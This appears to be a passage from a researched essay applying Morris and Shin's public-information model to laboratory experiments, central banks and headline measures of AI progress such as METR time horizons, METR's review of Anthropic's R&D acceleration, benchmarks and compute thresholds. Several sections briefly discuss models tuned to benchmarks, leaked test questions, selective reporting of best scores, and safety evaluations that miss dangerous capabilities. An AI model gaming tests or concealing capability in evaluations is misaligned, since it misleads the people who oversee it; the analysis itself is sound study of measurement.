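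The two experiments also gave different results for equally precise hints. When r was 1/2, the Lyon participants matched the equilibrium almost exactly, with a weight of 0.66, while those in Strasbourg used 0.56. The Lyon participants played in fixed groups of six and had to state an estimate before each matching choice, which may have made them think harder about the difference between the two tasks. The Lyon figure comes from only six groups.

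### When people choose how much to coordinate

Experimenters normally fix r, but people outside the laboratory can sometimes choose it. An investor who decides to resell a share next month, for example, is choosing to depend on other investors' opinions. Boun My, Cornand and Dos Santos Ferreira (2021), in *Public information and the concern for coordination*, let 252 participants in Strasbourg choose r. In each round, participants set their own r from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1, then saw two hints and chose a number.

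In theory, everyone should choose an r of 1 whenever one of the hints is public. If they all copy the public hint, they match perfectly and lose no points, however wrong the hint is. A participant paid for accuracy would lose points because of the hints' errors. People who could choose r would therefore stop caring about the fundamental and follow the public hint.

Participants went only part of the way. When the public and private hints were equally precise, they chose an average r of 0.63 in one treatment and 0.53 in another, where both hints were more precise. When both hints were private, the average was 0.35. The difference between 0.63 and 0.35 is just short of statistical significance by the usual standard, and groups under the same conditions varied widely, with averages ranging from 0.01 to 0.99 in one treatment.

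The average r was lowest, at 0.31, when one hint was public but the private hint was eight times as precise. Boun My and colleagues suggest that participants could not count on the others to copy the public hint. In their explanation, a participant who expects the others to choose their weights at random still prefers matching when the two hints are similar in quality, but does better by trying to be right when the private hint is much better. This explains the 0.31, but not why r was so far below 1 in the other treatments.

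In this experiment, people with very good private evidence tended to care less about matching others, which would also lead them to give a poor public signal less weight. When people choose r for themselves, their choice may therefore depend on how good their private evidence is.

### Evidence from central banks and lenders

Laboratory experimenters know the fundamental, the precision of every signal and usually r, while researchers working outside the laboratory mostly see forecasts, prices or loans and have to infer the rest.

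In the model, a more precise announcement brings forecasts closer together for any r below 1, including zero. So if forecasters agree more after a central bank publishes more, that is not evidence of overweighting.

Forecasters in two groups can disagree among themselves by the same amount for different reasons. Suppose β is 1 in both groups. In the first, r is 3/4 and the central bank's announcement is as precise as each private signal. In the second, r is 0, so nobody cares about matching, but the announcement is four times as precise as each private signal. Forecasters in both groups give the announcement a weight of 0.8 and typically differ from their group's average by 0.2. But the average forecast typically misses by 0.8 in the first group and only 0.4 in the second.

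A researcher could in principle tell the groups apart by the errors in their average forecasts. This would take years of data, because each round of a quarterly survey of 50 forecasters provides 50 observations of disagreement but only one of the shared error. The researcher would also need a separate estimate of the announcement's precision. Forecasters also may not want to match each other at all, since Gemmi and Valchev's evidence from the American survey suggests that they try to stand out.

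*Forward guidance*, in which a central bank describes where it expects to set interest rates, creates a further difficulty because a public signal in Morris and Shin's model carries information about the fundamental but cannot change it. A central bank controls the interest rate it describes and may feel bound by what it has said, so traders who follow its guidance closely may be right to do so.

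Some researchers have looked directly for harm in field data. Cornand and Heinemann cite Ehrmann and Fratzscher (2007), who studied how markets respond to statements by members of the committee that sets American interest rates. Ehrmann and Fratzscher argued that imprecise statements made the committee's later decisions harder to predict, as Morris and Shin's theory would suggest. Alternatively, members may speak less clearly when the committee is undecided, in which case its decisions would have been hard to predict anyway.

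Banks that lend to the same firm have a reason to match each other's decisions, because the firm is more likely to repay each of them if the others keep lending. Each bank therefore cares about what the others believe. Cornand and Heinemann cite a study by Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2009) of what happened when a credit registry made more information about borrowers public. On average, defaults rose, firms' debts fell permanently, and firms ended up borrowing from fewer lenders.

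These averages combine the two effects of public news. Some lenders learned something new about a borrower and would have responded even if they had cared nothing about the other lenders. A lender that already had the information is a better test, because it learned from publication only that the other lenders now knew too. If it also cut its lending, it probably did so because it expected the others to cut theirs.

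## How accurate the headline measures of AI progress are

Participants in the Lyon experiment knew the largest possible error in each hint but still gave the poor hint too much weight. People who follow AI have to estimate for themselves how far off a headline indicator might be. Part of its error is random, so it varies between measurements and averages out as they accumulate. The rest is bias, which pushes every measurement in the same direction. AI companies' private tests may share this bias, just as all the cousins may have read the same folk prediction.

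How much a bias matters depends on what people want to know. A ruler that doubles every length gives the wrong height for a child but the right percentage growth. Similarly, if the fundamental, θ, is how fast AI progress is speeding up, a constant exaggeration does little harm, but an exaggeration that grows over time looks just like acceleration.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's time horizon for an AI model is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR calculated it for the version of the chart that ended in May 2026. METR used 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result. Engineers made about four timed attempts at a typical task, and METR averaged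 the times of the successful ones. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate. Each AI model then attempted the tasks without help, usually several times.

METR fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures. In simplified form, it is

log[p / (1 − p)] = k(log₂ h − log₂ t)

where p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a human t minutes, and k measures how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h. If k is 0.6, for example, the model completes about 35% of tasks twice as long as its horizon and 65% of tasks half as long.

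A model with a 12-hour horizon fails half the time at tasks of that length, and the calculation does not include how long the model takes. The horizon therefore does not show that the model can work reliably for 12 hours.

### How far off a single estimate can be

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) reports these figures in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and warns against taking the 12 hours literally, although she works at METR. The top of the interval is about 12 times the bottom, or more than three and a half doublings, which is about 13 months of progress at the pace METR reported in November.

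The interval is so wide because METR had few long tasks. METR (2026) reported that its suite contained 31 tasks estimated to take a human eight hours or more, and that it had timed humans on only five of them. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that take longer than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14 of those at least some of the time. When a model can do most of the hardest tasks on a test, its results put only a loose upper limit on its ability.

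Running the same tasks again adds little information. METR's newer public data contain 24,008 runs, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), but the tasks belong to only 79 families of similar problems. A model that fails a task once tends to fail it again. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

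Cotra's forecasts show how much one new estimate can change a well-informed person's mind. On 14 January she predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. On 5 March, after the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, she guessed more than 100 hours. She relied less on that estimate than on the model's record on the longest tasks and on separate examples of AI agents completing large software projects. In November, Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, but they used a new and harder set of tasks, so it is still unclear which forecast was better.

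### Whether the trend is more reliable than the points

METR tests every model on the same tasks, so an unrepresentative selection may raise or lower all the horizons together. In that case, the growth rate can be more accurate than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler tested this by allowing for errors in the times recorded for humans. If those times are wrong by as much as people typically differ, every horizon could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Counting the humans' failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

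ErnestScribbler could not rule out one bias that would affect the trend. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers, it would underestimate how long those tasks take an ordinary professional. Newer models are the ones that complete hard tasks, so METR would underestimate their time horizons more than those of older models, and would therefore underestimate growth.

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, its estimated horizon for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes. With lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

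The starting date matters even more. With the expanded suite, the doubling time is 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The shorter doubling time could mean that progress sped up, but it is also estimated from fewer models. Measuring acceleration requires comparing two growth rates, each with its own error, so the chart is a less precise signal of θ than of the growth rate.

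Acceleration can also be an artefact of the scale. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI models and found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard, so a small improvement can carry a model across that whole range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart. If tasks that take humans several days are also similar in difficulty to one another, the chart would show acceleration when models reached them, even if the underlying pace of improvement had not changed.

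Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which equal steps always mean equal improvements, as they do on a thermometer. If so, "speeding up" has no precise meaning without a choice of measure. Nguyen and Fithian, however, do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart, and they found that METR's estimates almost exactly match a more general ability score from their own analysis. The chart may therefore track something real even where its hours are misleading.

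### From test tasks to real work

Software tasks with automatic scoring are convenient to test, but they are also the tasks that AI companies can most easily train models to do. In *reinforcement learning*, a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a good score, so the method works best when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had accelerated on three measures, but it cautioned that all three consist mainly of programming and mathematics and that progress on other kinds of work may not have accelerated as much.

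METR's November update tested this concern. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons on tasks with checkable answers were doubling about every 3.6 months. Models did worse when the work required judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also graded philosophical arguments less well than humans did. These results show that models do worse on work requiring judgment, but it would take several years of the same tests to show that they are also improving more slowly at it.

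Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap by comparing the length of task that models complete 80% of the time on benchmarks and in data that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their own companies. For the same models, the task lengths he inferred from benchmarks were 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, he inferred a task length of 26.7 hours, while his ratios imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

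Part of this difference may come from Naam's method. He converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, into hours instead of using METR's own measurements. Such conversions can give very high figures. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* used one to estimate a 50% horizon of 87 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months after Claude Opus 4.6. That is more than three times METR's longest November figure for public models, although METR used different tasks. If k is 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours has an 80% horizon of about 5.4 hours, which is a fifth of Naam's converted figure but still 27 times the 12 minutes at OpenAI.

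Naam also discusses the objection that some tasks in the companies' data may be impossible. If 15% of them were, a model would have to complete 94% of the rest to meet an 80% standard. With k at 0.6, its measured horizon would then be only a fifth as long. Impossible tasks could explain a good part of the gap, but explaining the full factor of 33 would require nearly a fifth of all tasks to be impossible.

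Naam's most important claim about acceleration is that the gap is growing. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. If Naam's interpretation is right, the chart's bias is increasing, and people who rely on it will overestimate θ. But METR gives every model the same tasks, while employees choose what to ask of a model. Five months of data from one company cannot rule out the possibility that employees give better models messier work, in which case the internal horizon could grow slowly even while the models improve quickly.

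AI companies' internal data are valuable because they probably have different errors from the benchmarks. But private tests that also consist of checkable coding problems will agree with METR's chart even where both are wrong about other work. Records of what employees got done are a more independent check.

Nathan Witkin's critique in Transformer, *Against the METR graph*, also discusses how people use the chart. Researchers, engineers and businesspeople repost it constantly, often to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the world's office work. Growth in METR's software tasks alone cannot establish that. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* reports that one of the chart's creators has replied to critics of the method and maintains that its central findings hold. The re-analyses by ErnestScribbler and by Nguyen and Fithian support him on the growth in software tasks, but they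 do not show that the same growth rate applies to other work.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The time-horizon chart measures finished models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, estimates how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before, which is closer to θ. It is also a public signal whose supporting evidence is mostly secret.

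The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

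The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with their pace between March 2024 and October 2025. The table gives the ratio of the new pace to the old.

| Basis of the estimate | New pace divided by old pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable ways to do the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
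| All developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval covers only random error within one method of analysis. The choice of method matters more, since it could reduce the acceleration to almost nothing or raise it above the interval. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

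The result also depends on models that outsiders cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that including Anthropic's recent internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. With only public models, he writes, one could argue that capability jumped once without a lasting change in pace.

METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of it to AI, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of what might slow progress down.

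METR said that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said that it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it disclosed that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore received the signal, y, but little of what they needed to judge its precision, α. Some news coverage also omitted METR's qualification that the estimate applied to well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

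In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI had greatly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The company's safety policy sets the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at a doubling of the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The public wording accurately summarised the central estimate, but it hid how close that estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain it was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models then in use was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning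 threshold.

People can also draw very different conclusions from the same headline figure. Cotra attributes a model's capability to both training compute and better software. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, software has to improve two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Assuming that their labour and this compute matter equally, Cotra squares the two-to-threefold figure, which magnifies any error in it, and estimates that doubling the pace at the start took a four-to-ninefold rise in researchers' effective labour. Because further improvements get harder to find, she thinks keeping up the faster pace now requires a rise of perhaps tenfold. Kwa (2026), also at METR, started instead from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. He inferred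 that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, but some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

### How benchmark scores lose precision

A benchmark can be accurate when it is new and nearly useless two years later. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model this decline. In the notation used here, a benchmark score is

y = θ + b + e/V

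where θ is now a model's true quality, b is the benchmark's bias, e is random noise, and V is the benchmark's *validity*, or how well its questions separate the best models from one another. The variance of the score's error is therefore Var(b) + Var(e)/V², and the precision, α, is one divided by this. If validity halves, the noise has four times the variance.

A benchmark's validity depends on its individual questions. A question is most informative when its difficulty is close to the limit of what the best models can do. If all the leading models get it right, or all get it wrong, it does not help to compare them. A question also becomes less useful if it has leaked into training data or developers have tuned their models to questions like it. As models improve, only the hardest questions still distinguish between them, and Esposito and Zhang argue that few experts can write more of those.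 They add that private producers will invest too little in replacements because most of the benefit goes to other people.

Combining this with Morris and Shin's model shows why it matters whether people notice the decline. The table uses r = 3/4, β = 1, a noise variance of 1 and an unknown bias with a variance of 1/4. Without the benchmark, the average squared miss would be 1.

| Validity (V) | Precision (α) | Equilibrium weight if people know α | Average squared miss if they know α | Average squared miss if they keep the original weight |
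|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 1/2 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 1.26 | 2.52 |
| 1/4 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 1.28 | 9.49 |

The benchmark is worth having when it is new, but once its validity has halved, people would be better off without it, even if they know how imprecise it has become. The loss grows little after that, because they give the score less and less weight. If they instead keep trusting it as much as they did when it was new, the loss becomes enormous.

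Saturation also makes a benchmark understate progress, which can be falsely reassuring. A model with a perfect score cannot improve on it, so anyone who watches only that benchmark will see no further progress. Leaks make progress look faster than it is, and the same score can have both biases.

Keeping benchmark questions secret to prevent leaks can stop developers from studying a test too closely, but it does not make the test measure the abilities customers need. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated the effects of secrecy with six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, investors, the media and 51 groups of customers. The developers learn from their scores which abilities each benchmark rewards, and can then invest in those abilities instead of the ones customers need. Dave and colleagues measured how far each benchmark score exceeded the satisfaction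 of the customers whose needs the benchmark matched best. Hiding the test material reduced this gap on most benchmarks but widened it on a few, depending on which abilities the hidden version rewarded. The simulation rests on many assumptions about how these groups behave, and Dave and colleagues present it as a source of hypotheses.

In the simulation, the published score is always a developer's best so far, which imitates how companies report results. Random error therefore biases the published score upward. If a company takes a noisy test ten times without getting any better, its best score will on average be about one and a half standard deviations too high.

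The way a company runs a test can affect the score more than which of its models it tests. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 100% with a software setup adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified the 100% score. The older GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapted one, so the newer model improved by 7.6 points and 0.1 points respectively. Someone who compared the older model's standard score with the newer model's adapted score would see a gain of 37 points in about two months.

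The standard setup is better for comparing companies' models because it treats them all alike, but the adapted setup may be closer to what a customer with good software can achieve. For measuring acceleration, using the same setup every time matters more than which setup is used, although the adapted setup can no longer show any improvement.

### Compute figures

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Regulators use it because a developer can count it before the model is finished and cannot easily tune it to a test. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 US executive order, revoked in 2025, required developers to report models above 10²⁶, and a 2025 California law on advanced AI uses the same threshold.

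Outsiders usually have to estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed the developer actually achieves, and the length of training. Suppose a company trains a model for 100 days on 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and achieves 40% of that speed. The total is about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. An outsider who assumed 15,000 chips, 30% and 80 days would get 3 × 10²⁵, and one who assumed 25,000 chips, 50% and 110 days would get 1.2 × 10²⁶. Modest errors in the inputs can therefore move an estimate across the American threshold.

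Even an exact count of compute would be an imperfect guide to capability because it leaves out software improvements. Cotra calls these "compute multipliers" because they let a developer get more capability from the same number of operations. If METR is right that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, someone who followed only compute figures would have missed it. Compute figures therefore understate capability by a growing amount, which makes them falsely reassuring.

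A legal threshold also discards most of the information in the compute figure. Models trained with 2 × 10²⁵ and 9 × 10²⁵ operations fall into the same category under both the European and the American thresholds, although one took more than four times as much compute. Two nearly identical models can also fall on opposite sides of a threshold. That may be acceptable for a law that decides whom to inspect. Dave and colleagues note that the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, so in that law the compute figure triggers an evaluation rather than replacing it. But the news that a model has crossed a threshold is only weak evidence about what the model can do.

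### Official evaluations and what outsiders can check

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test advanced models. Their announcements could be unusually precise public signals if the two bodies have access that other outsiders lack. The announcements may also carry extra weight simply because everyone expects others to notice an official statement.

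Evidence that a model can do something dangerous is stronger than evidence that it can't. A model that completes a dangerous task in a test is capable of it, but one that fails might have succeeded with different instructions or software. An evaluator who tried only the standard setup on ARC-AGI-3 would have concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra could not get a perfect score. A report that testers found no serious danger therefore tends to understate the risk, especially if the testers had little time or saw only an early version of the model. If several governments rely on the same tests, they may become complacent at the same time.

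Outsiders can check some of these methods. The UK institute developed Inspect, a free and widely used program for running tests, and METR adopted it in January 2026. When METR ran the same tasks on Inspect and on its old software, Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimated horizon was 164 minutes on Inspect and 122 minutes on the old software, while OpenAI's o3 had an estimated horizon of 78 minutes on Inspect and 94 minutes on the old software. Some of these differences were due to chance, but METR found that o3 and one other model scored significantly better on the old software. Outsiders could not have learned this from a one-line announcement of the results.

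METR publishes the outcomes of individual test runs, so Nguyen and Fithian could recalculate its horizons and show where they were weakest. Outsiders can't do that when an official body withholds its results. CAISI, the American government's testing body, appears to be moving toward withholding results, since ABC News reported that it had stopped publishing its research.

An independent reviewer with access to secret evidence can provide a partial check. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated AI research and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was poor evidence because its sample was small and its questions were vague. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact anything, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and say whether the findings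 depended on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table shows readers which parts of the argument they have to take on trust, but they still cannot tell whether they would have reached the same conclusion.

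## Whether the model fits the actors who watch AI progress

An AI company can set METR's chart beside its own secret test results, while most ministers and fund managers have little besides the chart. The difference matters because the harm in Morris and Shin's 2002 model depends on six premises, and few of the people who watch AI meet all of them:

1. Actors gain from matching each other.
2. They have private evidence.
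3. The errors in that evidence are independent.
4. The headline indicator is much less precise than that evidence.
5. Society gains nothing when they act together.
6. No actor is large enough to move the average.

Writers on AI have already argued over two of these premises. Those who model technology races have examined whether developers gain from doing what their rivals do, and those who debate "fire alarms" have considered whether it would be good for people to react together. The other premises come from economics, and applying them to AI is an extrapolation that is only as reliable as the evidence about what these actors know and want.

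### One headline, two audiences

Suppose for now that the other premises hold and only the quality of private evidence varies. A headline indicator measures how many times faster AI is progressing than it used to, with a typical error of 1 (α = 1). Developers' private evidence has a typical error of only a quarter (β = 16), while governments' private evidence is only as accurate as the headline indicator (β = 1). Members of each group care about matching one another, with r = 3/4.

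| | Developers (β = 16) | Governments (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight that accuracy alone would justify | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Equilibrium weight on the headline | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Welfare without the headline | −0.0625 | −1 |
| Welfare with the headline | −0.08 | −0.68 |

The headline hurts the developers and helps the governments, even though the governments react more to its errors. If the headline is wrong by 1, the governments' average action moves by 0.8 and the developers' by only 0.2. Developers lose because they give the headline more than three times the weight that its accuracy justifies, while governments give it only 1.6 times the justified weight.

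The governments' gain (0.32) is about 18 times the developers' loss (0.0175), so a publisher who cared equally about both groups would release the headline. A publisher would withhold it if they thought a developer's mistakes did more than about 18 times as much damage as a government's. That view is not absurd, since developers build the systems.

Each group's welfare and the weight it gives the headline also depend on whom it wants to match. If developers wanted to match the governments instead of one another, perhaps because they expected new rules, they would give the headline a weight of 0.62. Their welfare would fall to −0.40, although their own evidence was as good as before. If governments wanted to match the developers, they would give the headline a weight of 0.58 instead of 0.8, and their welfare would rise to −0.51.

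### Racing is not the same as matching

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, and Anthropic's chief executive signed it. By one count, the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, so the statement is better evidence of what some senior people want than of what the companies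 would do.

The request could rest on either of two different situations. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to two suspects, each of whom does better by confessing, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both kept silent. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, a company's best choice doesn't depend on its rival's choice, which corresponds to an r of 0. The value of r may even be negative if one company's restraint puts the prize within a rival's reach and so gives the rival more reason to go on. With an r of −3/4, the developers in the example would give the headline a weight of only 0.03, and the headline would leave them slightly better off (−0.0595 against −0.0625).

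Under the alternative, each company would slow down if it could be sure that the others were slowing too. Companies would then really want to match each other, so r would be positive, and pacing tools would be worth asking for because they would let a company check on its rivals instead of guessing. Successful tools would probably strengthen the coordination motive. If so, they would also make companies more sensitive to whatever public measure of progress they all used to decide when to slow down.

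Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled the race itself. Each team has a capability somewhere between 0 and a maximum, M, with all values equally likely, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. That AI then succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. *Enmity* measures how much a team minds losing: at 0 it is happy for anyone to succeed, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When M is high, skill counts for more than cutting corners. For two teams, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

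| M | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The outcome is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only when every team is weak. If capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close behind, however strong both are. Two strong teams can easily be close, which is why making capabilities public does more harm than keeping them secret in the lower half of the table.

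In these races the strongest team always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. They found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if a small lead makes a large difference to the chance of winning. In the example they plot, public knowledge becomes more dangerous once an evenly matched state can raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 65% by giving up a tenth of the maximum level of safety. If luck matters more than that, public knowledge is safer, because states that learn they are far apart stop competing.

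Their historical cases show both effects. Before October 1957 the United States knew that the Soviet Union had a satellite programme, but President Eisenhower had given the American one low priority. Sputnik then showed everyone that the Soviets were ahead and the gap was small, and the United States launched its own satellite within four months. In the missile race, Soviet leaders boasted without offering proof. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. When the Americans discovered their mistake in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Better public information could have prevented much of that build-up.

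A leaderboard that shows two AI companies close together resembles Sputnik, while one that shows a rival far behind may calm both sides. *Safety Not Guaranteed* reaches a related result for states that are only moderately hostile, where the one that is behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. News that it has caught up could then be especially dangerous.

But this harm is different from the one Morris and Shin described. The teams in these models do not overweight anything, and when capabilities are public they learn them exactly. The harm comes from teams correctly learning that the race is close. A more precise chart would eventually eliminate overweighting but would not prevent this harm.

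The premise that actors want to match each other's actions is easier to accept for investors who plan to sell soon than for governments, which probably have mixed motives. A government that fears losing AI companies to countries with looser rules wants its own rules to resemble theirs, but it may also be tempted to leave restraint to other countries.

### How good the developers' private evidence is

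In the example, developers' evidence was 16 times as precise as the headline. With r at 3/4, having the headline is worse than having none only if their evidence is more than twice as precise, so whether the headline does harm depends largely on how well developers can measure their own progress.

AI labs' published estimates of how much AI contributes to their own research do not inspire much confidence. Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development and puts the figure for February at under 1%, but it relied on ratings from its own models (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). The following month its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu,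 said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The lab may have changed in those few weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have described AI's contribution more generously than the lab's analysts did.

The share of work that AI leads is also a poor guide to speed. If the 26% now took no time and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. For that to be true, AI must be speeding up much of the work that people still lead, or something other than AI must be contributing. Lorica reports that METR thought other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

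If Google's figure is taken as 1, meaning no change, and Anthropic's as 2, the gap gives a rough idea of precision. Two independent estimates of the same quantity that differ by 1 suggest that each is typically off by about 0.7, which is a precision of 2. At that precision, with an α of 1 and an r of 3/4, developers' welfare is the same with the headline as without it (−0.5). Two numbers are a very small sample, however, and the companies may be reporting different facts, because Anthropic's research may really have sped up while Google's did not. In that case each company knows itself well but has weaker evidence about the field as a whole.

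METR writes that even with access to the raw internal evidence, its own researchers and Anthropic's both remained significantly uncertain about how to put it together. Anthropic observed a roughly fourfold productivity gain and estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a gain about ten times as large, or roughly fortyfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that about fivefold would be enough, if productivity means how much faster researchers get through their work, and puts the figure implied by another group's model at around eightfold. A fourfold gain would nearly double the pace if fivefold is enough, but would be barely noticeable if fortyfold is needed.

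### Mistakes that developers share

Even precise private evidence may contain errors common to every company. Staff surveys are one example, since people everywhere may overrate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) asked people how much AI had increased the value of their work. They said 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any subgroup, possibly because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate such gains. METR also saw signs that the highest answers were exaggerated. If employees of three companies all exaggerate by the same amount, their surveys share the same error and are not independent evidence, even if they agree.

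When developers' private errors are correlated, they rely more on their own evidence, which weakens the case that they overreact to headlines. In the example with β at 16, the headline stops doing harm once that correlation exceeds about 0.62. Developers are then less exposed to errors in the headline, but they remain exposed to the error they share.

The calculation also makes the doubtful assumption that the headline's error is independent of the errors in private signals. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a study of how AI is speeding up AI development, combines public benchmarks with previously unreleased internal data. If a company's private view draws on the same benchmarks as the headline, a flaw in those benchmarks distorts both. Once a company publishes its internal figures, those private signals also become headlines.

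Most governments and investors have some evidence of their own. A ministry may run a testing institute, and a fund may talk to customers. But few have evidence twice as precise as the best public measures, so the premise that the headline is the worse source mostly doesn't hold for them. A government with good access to unreleased models could be an exception, as could an investor with a seat on a company's board.

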